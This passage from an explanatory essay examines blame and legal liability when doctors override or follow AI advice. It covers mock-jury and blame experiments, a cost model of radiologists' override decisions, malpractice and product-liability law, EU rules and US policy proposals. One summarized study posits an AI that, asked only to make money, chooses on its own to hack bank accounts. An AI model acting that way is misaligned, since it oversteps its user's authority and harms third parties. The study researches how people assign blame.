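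Hospitals will have to decide what to do before anyone runs that test. Bernstein describes the choice in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) as a trade-off, since a second reading takes time but probably lowers the legal risk when the radiologist misses something. If jurors respond to the number of readings and not to their quality, a hospital could get much of that legal benefit from a hurried first reading that rarely changes a report. (Whether the law would require either reading is a separate question.)

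### Knowing how it ended

Every juror in these experiments knew that the patient had a bleed and had suffered because of it. Knowing this can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, and *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it.

Hindsight bias is a particular problem in radiology because the image still exists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and even lay jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. An AI's mark on the scan makes this worse, because it points to the right place and was made before the injury.

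Suppose the chance of a bleed after an AI flag and a careful reading was 9%, but a juror who knows the outcome thinks it was 50%. Applying the earlier rule for when to look again, the juror could then blame a radiologist for skipping a second look that a 9% chance didn't justify.

Outcome bias could have raised the percentages in every group of the mock-jury experiments, but it cannot by itself explain the differences between groups, since all the patients came to harm. More than half of the participants found fault with the radiologist even when the story contained no AI, although careful radiologists miss some bleeds. To measure the effect of the outcome, researchers would have to show another group the same radiologist overriding the same kind of flag in a patient who turns out to be healthy. Most of the overrides in the opening example end that way, without a lawsuit.

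### When following the AI does the harm

A doctor can also harm a patient by following an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compared reactions to this error with reactions to harm caused by rejecting the advice. Their story, about a woman with ovarian cancer, came from an American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). A hospital's AI recommends either the standard or a non-standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. In every version, the doctor's choice harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

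| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Overridden | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The American public rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. The AI's recommendation therefore affected ratings at least as much as established practice did. German doctors were more lenient overall, but they were clearly harsher on a colleague who gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice than on one who gave it on the AI's advice. Their opinion matters because German courts rely heavily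 on court-appointed medical experts. Among the German public, the AI's recommendation made almost no difference to the ratings of doctors who gave a non-standard dose.

These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, they come from a single story, and the doctors all worked at university hospitals. But they are in the same direction as the mock-jury results. When a patient is harmed, observers usually judge the doctor less harshly if the doctor agreed with the AI. The ratings don't measure how often patients would be harmed if doctors followed the AI or overrode it, which a doctor deciding whether to override also needs to know.

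### Sharing blame with a machine

The mock jurors judged only the radiologist. When researchers ask about the human and the AI separately, the AI's involvement can make the human look *less* responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, as another car approached with right of way. An AI assistant was either switched off or advised the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story ended with or without a crash. Participants rated statements about responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

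After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant had been active. Whether it used voice or vibration made no difference. Participants also gave an active assistant much more credit than blame, rating it 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed. Yet participants in every group described the assistant as a tool.

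In a second experiment, 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that did not use AI. The researchers found no shift in responsibility and concluded that people share it only with AI. That conclusion holds for the device, whose rating did not rise when it was switched on. It is less clear for the driver, whose average rating still fell by 17 points, although the main analysis did not find this change significant.

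These results seem to conflict with those from the mock juries, which judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI was correct. One possible reason is that jurors were asked only about the radiologist, so they could not blame anyone else. Another is that the radiologist openly contradicted the AI, whereas a driver who crashes after a warning may have tried to act on it.

Better evidence for the second explanation comes from an experiment that separated following advice from defying it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping all of 100 points, worth £4, and giving 40 of them to a climate charity. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 urging them either to keep the money or to share it. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish them. Each could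 spend up to 20 of their own points, and every point spent took three from the person being punished.

| Advice the person had received | Points spent punishing those who kept everything | Points spent punishing those who shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| To keep everything | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| To share | 6.1 | 1.7 |

People who kept everything received more punishment if they had ignored good advice and less if they had followed bad advice. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The mock-jury and driving results both fit this pattern, if we assume that people thought the driver had not defied the AI.

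More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that people who shared the money *against* advice received slightly more punishment than people who shared it with no advice. This small effect suggests that some observers dislike defiance of advice even when the advice was bad. If so, a radiologist might get a little blame even for overriding a false alarm from an AI.

However, the advice in this experiment was morally good or bad, whereas the AI's flag in the brain-scan case is a factual claim. Someone who ignores a plea for generosity reveals something about their motives. A radiologist who overrides a flag usually wants a correct report, as the AI's developer does, but disagrees about what the scan shows. Observers who judge the two alike are likely to be unfair to the radiologist.

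Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the advisor). When people followed advice to keep everything, the average rating was 38 for human advisors and 36 for AI. When people kept everything despite advice to share, the average was still about 16. Perhaps some participants thought a better advisor would have been more persuasive, or just avoided the end of the scale.

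### Adding the developer to the story

How people judge a user also depends on who else is involved in the scenario. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies with British and American participants about an AI that steals money by hacking bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the method, and participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

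When the user had ordered the hacking, observers gave the user an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user's average was 50 and the AI's was 74. These ratings changed little when the AI also chose the goal.

Another study reversed the roles, with an AI telling a person to hack the accounts and the person doing it. The person received about 87 for blame and the AI about 57. An AI that gives an instruction therefore gets much less blame than a person who gives the same one. Leib and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between AI and human advisors, but it was only about 2 points. The gap may be larger here because the hacking story involves a crime, or because an order implies more control than advice does.

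Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer had not run the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, although it was far removed from the theft. They saw the user as less of a cause than participants in the earlier study had, especially when the user had only asked the AI to make money. They saw the AI's role much as the earlier participants had.

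None of these stories involves a person who rejects correct advice, so they can't show how a jury would judge the radiologist. But they suggest that the mock-jury percentages depend partly on who is on trial. A juror who also heard that the developer had set a low threshold for flags, or that the hospital had allowed twenty seconds per scan, might well find less fault with the radiologist. A juror who never heard those facts would then find more, which is one way people end up in a moral crumple zone.

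### Feeling responsible

Decision-makers also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving all six available to some participants and four, two or one to others. In the first nine emergencies, the AI was always right and never removed the correct action. In the last one, the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

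Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause it. But participants with two actions available felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of available actions did not affect how responsible participants thought the developer was.

No action could have prevented the last crash, so none of the participants' choices caused it under the but-for test. They seem to have felt responsible because they had a choice, even though it couldn't prevent the crash. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". For example, a hospital might let its radiologists reject an AI's recommendation but never give them time to consider doing so. The radiologists would feel responsible for the result despite having little influence on it.

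Participants with a single option made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, while those with two did no better than those with six. In this task, the AI improved decisions only when it left people no choice, which was also when they felt less responsible.

### Choosing an advisor to share the blame

Expecting blame may affect whether people choose a human or an algorithmic advisor. In a University of Haifa experiment, *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 people considered medical or financial decisions, rated how responsible a human and an algorithmic advisor would be, and chose between them. They saw the human as more responsible, which made them more likely to choose the human, even after the researchers controlled for how competent each advisor seemed. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be a wish to share responsibility with someone.

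Experienced managers seem to behave similarly. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch ran an experiment in which managers making sales forecasts received advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI. They varied whether the managers could plausibly blame the advisor for a bad forecast. Managers focused on accuracy when they couldn't share the blame, and on sharing it when they could. They preferred to share it with humans, unless they saw the AI as socially competent, meaning easy to interact with.

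In practice, it is hard to tell whether a manager follows advice to improve a forecast or to avoid blame. An advisor makes a good scapegoat if the manager's boss respects them, and bosses tend to respect advisors who are usually right. Giving such an advisor's forecast more weight may therefore serve both motives. The motives lead to different choices only when the more accurate advisor is also harder to blame, as an AI might be. A manager might then reject a correct forecast from the AI in favour of a worse one from a colleague.

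Such a manager may be wrong about how others will react. Leib and colleagues found that following bad advice from an AI reduced punishment just as much as following bad advice from a person. If bosses react like those participants, an AI's advice would protect a manager from punishment about as much as a colleague's would.

### Agreeing to be safe

AI advice protects people from blame only if they follow it. Baird, a researcher on the mock-jury studies, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". In Baird's view, patients experience anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary tests as a result.

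Some evidence suggests that radiologists feel this pressure. Besides the legal worries mentioned earlier, 20 of the 65 whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. A few worried about AI results that arrived after they had signed a report, and one wrote that the AI "could potentially 'frame' me". The survey did not measure whether they ordered more tests as a result. The earlier finding that bail judges followed recommendations to detain more often just before an election comes closer to showing a change in behaviour.

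McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of behaviour in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In most models of advice, a recommendation affects a decision only by giving the decision-maker information. In theirs, the decision-maker also faces an extra penalty for departing from the recommendation. The penalty might be an audit or a lawsuit, or it might be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more keenly when they could have avoided it by doing the expected thing.

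In the opening example, the AI flagged 98 scans that the radiologist thought were clear. Nine of them show a bleed and 89 do not. Suppose missing a bleed does 100 units of harm, and acting on a false flag does 15, through an extra scan and a delay in treating a clot. Suppose also that the radiologist cares about patients but suffers a personal penalty of 100 for each override that turns out to be wrong.

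| Policy for the 98 scans | Harm to patients | Penalty to the radiologist | Total the radiologist considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override every flag | 9 × 100 = 900 | 9 × 100 = 900 | 1,800 |
| Act on every flag | 89 × 15 = 1,335 | 0 | 1,335 |

Overriding is better for the patients, but a radiologist who counts the penalty does better by acting on every flag. Fear of blame therefore adds 435 units of harm, an increase of almost half. Someone who saw only the results might still be impressed, because the radiologist would have caught nine more bleeds.

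More generally, write *p* for the chance of a bleed, H for the harm of missing one, C for the harm of acting on a false flag and K for the penalty. The radiologist overrides the flag when *p*(H + K) is less than (1 − *p*)C, which means when

p < C / (C + H + K)

Without a penalty, this radiologist would override the flag whenever the chance of a bleed was below 15/115, or 13%. With the penalty, the threshold falls to 15/215, or 7%. The penalty doesn't change the decision when the chance is below 7% or above 13%. Between those values it does harm, because the radiologist accepts a flag they would override if they thought only of the patient.

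A penalty could also do some good, because many experts give correct advice too little weight and fear of blame might lead them to give it more. Suppose the radiologist thinks a flagged scan has a 10% chance of showing a bleed when the true figure is 30%. The penalty would make them act on a flag they would otherwise wrongly override. But when their estimate of 10% is correct, the same penalty causes a needless scan. Like a general instruction to trust the AI, the penalty makes people follow more advice, whether it is correct or not.

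McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm could sometimes withhold its recommendation. If the hospital never displayed the weak flags in the example, the radiologist would have no recommendation to depart from and would report all 98 scans as clear, and the harm would be 900 instead of 1,335. With a more accurate product, withholding flags would be a serious mistake. If 30 of 100 weakly flagged scans showed a bleed, reporting them all as clear would do 3,000 units of harm, compared with 1,050 for acting on every flag.

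A hospital could instead try to change what radiologists expect to be blamed for. It could review a random sample of flagged scans, including overrides that proved right and flags that led to needless tests, and assess how carefully the radiologist had looked. The hospital would then not penalize a careful radiologist for being unlucky. It can't control a jury in this way, but it can record the AI's error rate and any reading made before the flag appeared. In the brain-bleed experiments, jurors were much less likely to find fault when they heard either piece of information.

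## Legal liability when correct advice is not used

The mock jurors only had to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In a real lawsuit, the patient would have to prove more than a breach of that duty, and could also sue the hospital and the AI's developer. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that there are few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology. Courts will therefore mostly apply older rules, which differ between countries and between US states.

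### What the patient has to prove

Most claims against doctors are for negligence. The patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the legal standard, that this failure caused an injury, and that the injury led to a loss the law compensates.

The duty is rarely in dispute. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care, even if the two never meet.

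The standard of care is what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances, which here include the AI's flag. Missing a bleed does not by itself breach that standard, because competent radiologists miss some. The patient's expert might testify that a competent radiologist takes a second look when a flag contradicts the first reading. The radiologist's expert might reply that half of the flags are false and competent radiologists dismiss them every day. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand weighed precautions using the rule given earlier for a second look, but courts in medical cases usually rely on expert testimony rather than a calculation.

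To decide causation, the court has to ask what would have happened after a proper second look, because the law required the radiologist to take care, not to agree with the AI. Showing that the AI was right is therefore not enough. Suppose a second look finds only 30% of the bleeds that the first one missed. Then this patient would probably have received the drug anyway. Under the traditional rule, the patient must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so the claim fails even if the radiologist was careless. If a colleague on call would have found 60% of those bleeds, and a competent radiologist would have asked that colleague, the patient can recover full damages.

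Some US states, including Massachusetts, soften this rule in medical cases by compensating patients for a *lost chance*. A patient who lost a 30% chance of avoiding $1,000,000 in losses would receive $300,000.

Finally, the patient can get compensation only for the harm the carelessness added. If the original bleed would have caused half of the disability even without the drug, the radiologist does not have to pay for that half.

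### Standard and non-standard advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out when a doctor is liable for following or rejecting an AI's treatment advice. They assumed that the law holds doctors to standard care, meaning what competent doctors normally do.

| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
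|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No injury | Injury, doctor liable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Injury, doctor not liable | No injury |
| Non-standard care, but right | No injury | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Non-standard care, and wrong | Injury, doctor liable | No injury |

A doctor who rejects correct advice is liable only if the advice was also standard. Suppose an AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a chemotherapy drug because of something rare about the patient. A doctor who gives the usual dose harms the patient but is not liable, because other competent doctors would have done the same. If the AI correctly recommends the usual dose and the doctor gives an unusual one, the doctor is liable.

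This protects doctors from being judged in hindsight, since nobody can tell at the time whether an unusual recommendation is right. But Price and colleagues pointed out that the safest course for doctors is to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes its advice in the cases where it could improve on normal practice.

The grid fits treatment better than diagnosis, because a diagnosis such as "This scan shows a bleed" is a claim about a patient and is neither standard nor non-standard care. In the brain-scan case, a court would have to ask whether the radiologist handled the disagreement in the standard way. If competent radiologists normally look again at flagged scans, a radiologist who didn't is in much the same position as a doctor who rejected standard treatment. If they normally trust their first reading, the radiologist is probably not liable.

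### When using AI becomes customary

Price and colleagues expected the standard of care to change as doctors adopted AI. Once most cancer specialists follow a well-tested dosing system, its unusual recommendations become standard care too, and a doctor who rejects a correct one may be liable. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and colleagues therefore advised physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much to trust it.

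Courts can hold people liable for not using a technology even if few others have adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the forecasts. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court held the owners liable, and Judge Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a useful device. Courts have usually deferred more to custom in medicine. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, approved a statement on malpractice that puts less weight on custom and more on whether the care was reasonable.

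For radiologists, the new custom may be to take disagreements with the software seriously, without necessarily accepting every flag. If most hospitals send overridden flags to a second reader, a hospital that doesn't will have to explain why. A custom can also become outdated. Radiologists who got used to dismissing flags from the early software in the Danish study would be poorly prepared for a later version that raises far fewer false alarms.

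Always following the AI would not be legally safe either. The American Medical Association notes in its AI principles that a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who never questions a recommendation would struggle to show any such effort.

### Liability for a correct product

The patient may also be able to sue the developer under *product liability*. US law recognises defects in how a company made a particular item, in its design, and in its instructions and warnings. A design or a warning can be defective even when the AI's output is right.

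The dosing tool described earlier, which printed the same kidney note for every patient, is an example. A patient with kidney failure could argue that a more selective warning would have been a safer design at little cost. The developer would answer that the note was accurate and visible. A court would then have to consider whether the developer should have foreseen that doctors would stop reading it.

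Developers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. If a developer knows that people often ask what can replace salt without saying why, it could hardly claim that a misreading like the one doctors suspected in the bromide case was unforeseeable. It would have a much better defence if the user had read a clear warning against eating bromide and eaten it anyway.

US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against a chatbot company proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling in one case, but the distinction might help people who misused correct advice, since they object to how the product presented the advice, not to its content.

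A hospital can be liable for its own negligence as well as its employees'. It could be negligent, for example, if it gives radiologists only twenty seconds per scan, doesn't tell them a product's false-alarm rate, or lets alerts arrive after they have signed their reports. A record of hundreds of rejected late alerts could be important evidence that the hospital knew about the delay.

### What the developer can say in reply

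Developers can argue that the doctor's decision was an *intervening cause* that breaks the link between their product and the injury. This argument generally works only if the decision was unforeseeable. It is foreseeable that a radiologist will dismiss a flag after a hundred false ones, so the argument is weak for a developer whose fault was setting the threshold too low. It is stronger when a doctor deliberately disregards a clear and timely warning, but in that case the developer has probably done nothing wrong.

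The *learned-intermediary rule* comes from lawsuits over prescription drugs. It lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can judge what the information means for a particular patient. The warning must still be adequate, so a developer that published its error rates in a manual for the hospital's purchasing department, and showed radiologists nothing, might not be able to rely on the rule. The rule also wouldn't normally protect the developer of a chatbot that people use at home, because no doctor stands between the developer and the user.

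A manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may still be liable if it does not also warn the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a surgeon used the company's robot to remove the prostate of a very obese patient, who suffered serious complications. The company had advised surgeons to avoid such patients in their early operations, so the surgeon had correct advice and did not use it. A jury found for the company, but Washington's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should also have considered whether the company had warned the hospital, which decided who was allowed to operate with the robot.

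Contracts can also affect who is liable. Alicia Sampson sued after her husband died following heart screening at an Alabama clinic. The screening programme included up to 31 physical tests, according to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. A lower court ruled without a trial for the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise, the company behind the screening. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court upheld that ruling in part, reversed it in part and sent the case back. HeartWise avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

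Such a clause is evidence of who was supposed to decide. It should help a developer less if the developer's confusing display led the doctor to misread correct advice, because the patient would then be complaining about the display, and nobody would dispute that the doctor made the decision.

A developer can also blame the user's misuse. Unforeseeable misuse may defeat the claim completely. If the misuse was foreseeable but careless, a court will more often divide the fault, and the rules for dividing it can matter more than the percentages assigned.

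### Dividing $1,000,000 among three defendants

Suppose a jury awards the brain-scan patient $1,000,000 and finds the doctor 60% at fault, the hospital 25% and the AI's vendor 15%. Under *several liability*, each pays only its own share, or $600,000, $250,000 and $150,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others.

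The two rules give the patient the same amount as long as everyone can pay. Suppose instead that the doctor is not an employee of the hospital and can pay only $200,000, which leaves a $400,000 shortfall.

| Rule | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Vendor pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
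| Joint and several, and the hospital indemnifies the vendor | $200,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

In the second row, the hospital and the vendor split the missing $400,000 in proportion to their fault, 25 to 15, so the hospital pays another $250,000 and the vendor another $150,000. The patient bears the risk that a defendant can't pay under several liability, but the other defendants bear it under joint and several liability. As a result, the vendor pays 30% of the damages although it was only 15% at fault, and it could pay even more if the hospital couldn't pay its full share either. Many US states combine the two rules, for example by applying joint liability only to defendants above a certain share of the fault.

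The last row adds an *indemnity clause*, in which the hospital promises to cover the vendor's losses from such lawsuits. The clause shifts $300,000 of liability from the vendor to the hospital, but it doesn't change what the patient can collect. The patient never signed it and can still demand the money from the vendor, which must then get it back from the hospital. If the hospital goes bankrupt, the vendor can recover little of that money.

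An indemnity clause can also weaken a vendor's incentive to prevent the harm. A vendor that has passed all of its liability to hospitals saves no money on lawsuits by making its flags clearer, although it may still want to protect its reputation. Hospitals could refuse to sign or demand a lower price in return, but a small hospital buying from a large vendor may not have much choice.

If the doctor is the hospital's employee, the hospital is normally liable for the doctor's share as well. It would then owe the patient $850,000 under several liability, even though the jury found it only 25% at fault.

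### When the injured person ignored the warning

The patient in the brain-scan case did nothing wrong, but someone who consults a chatbot at home may be both the decision-maker and the person injured. Suppose a chatbot warns a user not to combine two medicines, but puts the warning near the end of a long reply. The user sees it, takes both medicines and suffers losses of $1,000,000. A jury finds the user 60% at fault for ignoring the warning and the developer 40% at fault for burying it.

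Under *pure comparative fault*, which California and New York use, the user's share of fault reduces the award but never eliminates it, so the user would receive $400,000. Texas bars recovery by anyone who is more than 50% at fault, so the user would receive nothing there.

| User's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Barred above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
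| 51% | $490,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 |

Under the second rule, a single percentage point of fault can cost the user half a million dollars. That is a large sum to depend on a jury's impression of how visible a warning was, especially when jurors have no formula for deciding whether the user's share is 50% or 51%. Supporters of the rule can reply that people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries shouldn't be able to make others pay for them. Florida adopted the rule in 2023 for most negligence claims but excluded medical malpractice. A few states, such as Alabama and Virginia, go further and generally bar a negligence claim if the injured person was at fault at all.

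The effect of a 60% share of fault therefore depends heavily on who bears it. The patient could still recover everything from the other defendants under joint and several liability when the doctor was 60% at fault, but the injured user who was 60% at fault would receive at most $400,000 under any of these rules.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a similar distinction. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still cover older ones. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took reasonable care.

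A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, and courts must consider its presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration while using a machine, and warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore could not remedy a dangerous display just by adding a warning in small print.

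Under Article 13, a court can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was also at fault. A third party's fault is not grounds for reducing what the manufacturer owes that person. Suppose a confusing display and a careless radiologist together cause €1,000,000 of harm to a patient. The developer can owe the patient the full amount and must then try to recover part of it from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. If a home user ignores a buried warning, a court can reduce the award, but the directive doesn't say by how much and sets no 50% threshold.

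The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A flag that was right, clear and on time is not a defect, however badly the radiologist handled it. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if a company refuses, which should help patients who suspect that a developer knew its display was confusing. The directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but national law governs claims against doctors who use a product badly. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault when AI was involved.

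### Human oversight and scores that decide

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A separate article requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

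These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products, which covers most medical-imaging software. Amendments in 2026 postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so a patient harmed in December 2026 can't yet rely on Article 14.

Article 14 names over-reliance as a danger but doesn't mention rejecting correct advice. The duty to make output interpretable still covers many of the misreadings described earlier. The Act doesn't give patients a right to compensation. But once Article 14 applies, a breach could help them claim it under the liability directive, which presumes a product is defective if it breaks safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

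European law can also treat an AI's output as a decision, even when a person makes the final choice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, neither company might have to explain the score to her, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

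The ruling concerns data-protection rights and doesn't settle who pays for an injury, but it means courts may look at what the human does in practice. A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a low score has left most of the decision to SCHUFA. The radiologist in the opening example overrides 98 of 180 flags, so the AI isn't making the radiologist's decisions.

### Two bills and an exemption

Members of the US Congress have proposed both reducing and increasing AI developers' liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors made by AI that doctors, lawyers and other learned professionals use in their work. In return, developers would have to publish technical descriptions of their models and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures. They would lose the protection if they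 failed to keep these documents up to date, and it would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

The bill assumes that a professional who knows an AI's limits is the best person to guard against its mistakes. That is reasonable for a radiologist who has the error rates and time to look again, but less so if the hospital requires the AI and allows twenty seconds per scan, because documentation of the AI's limits doesn't give the radiologist more time to check its output.

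The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use contracts to escape that liability. The user of the medicine chatbot would no longer have to persuade a court that software is a product.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also influences these disputes. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. According to FDA guidance revised in January 2026, exempt software must advise health professionals, not patients, and let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so bleed detectors remain medical devices.

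To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to leave the decision with the doctor and show the reasons for the AI's advice. The guidance doesn't specify who is liable, but meeting these conditions gives the developer a better argument in court that the doctor's own judgment caused the harm. Regulation as a device doesn't automatically shield a developer from liability. The US Supreme Court has held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's design and warnings, but most AI products reach the market through a less demanding process that usually doesn't block them.

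### What American doctors are asking for

Doctors have pressed hardest for a change in these rules. In most US states, health-care providers are liable when something goes wrong while they are using AI, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). The AMA has argued for years that the law should limit physicians' liability for AI. In its response to the White House's AI action plan, it said that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt the technology. If so, some correct advice goes unused because physicians never ask the AI for it.

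In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for dividing responsibility when clinical AI harms patients. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities, and that it argues physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system is outside their control. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Tanner summarises its general principle as the view that accountability should lie with whoever is best positioned to understand an AI tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

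That principle would often make the developer or the hospital responsible, as in several of the earlier cases. But if a radiologist with plenty of time dismisses a reliable flag in two seconds, the radiologist was best positioned to prevent the harm, and a doctors' organisation that accepts the principle has to accept that the radiologist is responsible.

In November the AMA adopted a more specific policy. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It holds that hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible if this leads to harmful errors.

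The policy seems to be written for cases where the AI's advice is wrong. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check it. The policy would help the radiologist in the opening case much less. Overriding a flag may well count as using the product as intended, since the radiologist is supposed to have the final say, but the product didn't injure the patient. A law that followed the policy closely would protect a doctor who accepted a false flag and leave one who rejected a correct flag exposed to the usual malpractice claim. Doctors would then have another reason to agree with the AI when they think it is wrong.

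The disclosure rule could do more for that radiologist than the shield, because performance data would help them judge the flag and, if sued, defend their decision.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor how well AI systems perform, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. Hospitals have less to gain from the AMA's proposal on required products, which would hold them responsible for their own choices. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents that act more independently.

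AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed was addressing regulation, but monitoring also matters in lawsuits, because a vendor that doesn't monitor its product after release will not find out that doctors keep rejecting its correct advice. Some companies seem willing to accept a share of the liability. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and that the state is considering shared liability.

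For patients, the main objection to shielding doctors from liability is that it could remove the defendant who owes the most. Suppose an AI's advice was wrong, a jury would have put 60% of the fault on the doctor, and a new law protects the doctor. In a state with several liability, a patient with losses of $1,000,000 would receive only $400,000 unless the law also moved the doctor's share to someone else. The AMA wants manufacturers and vendors to bear the responsibility in such cases, and possibly the health systems that require their products.
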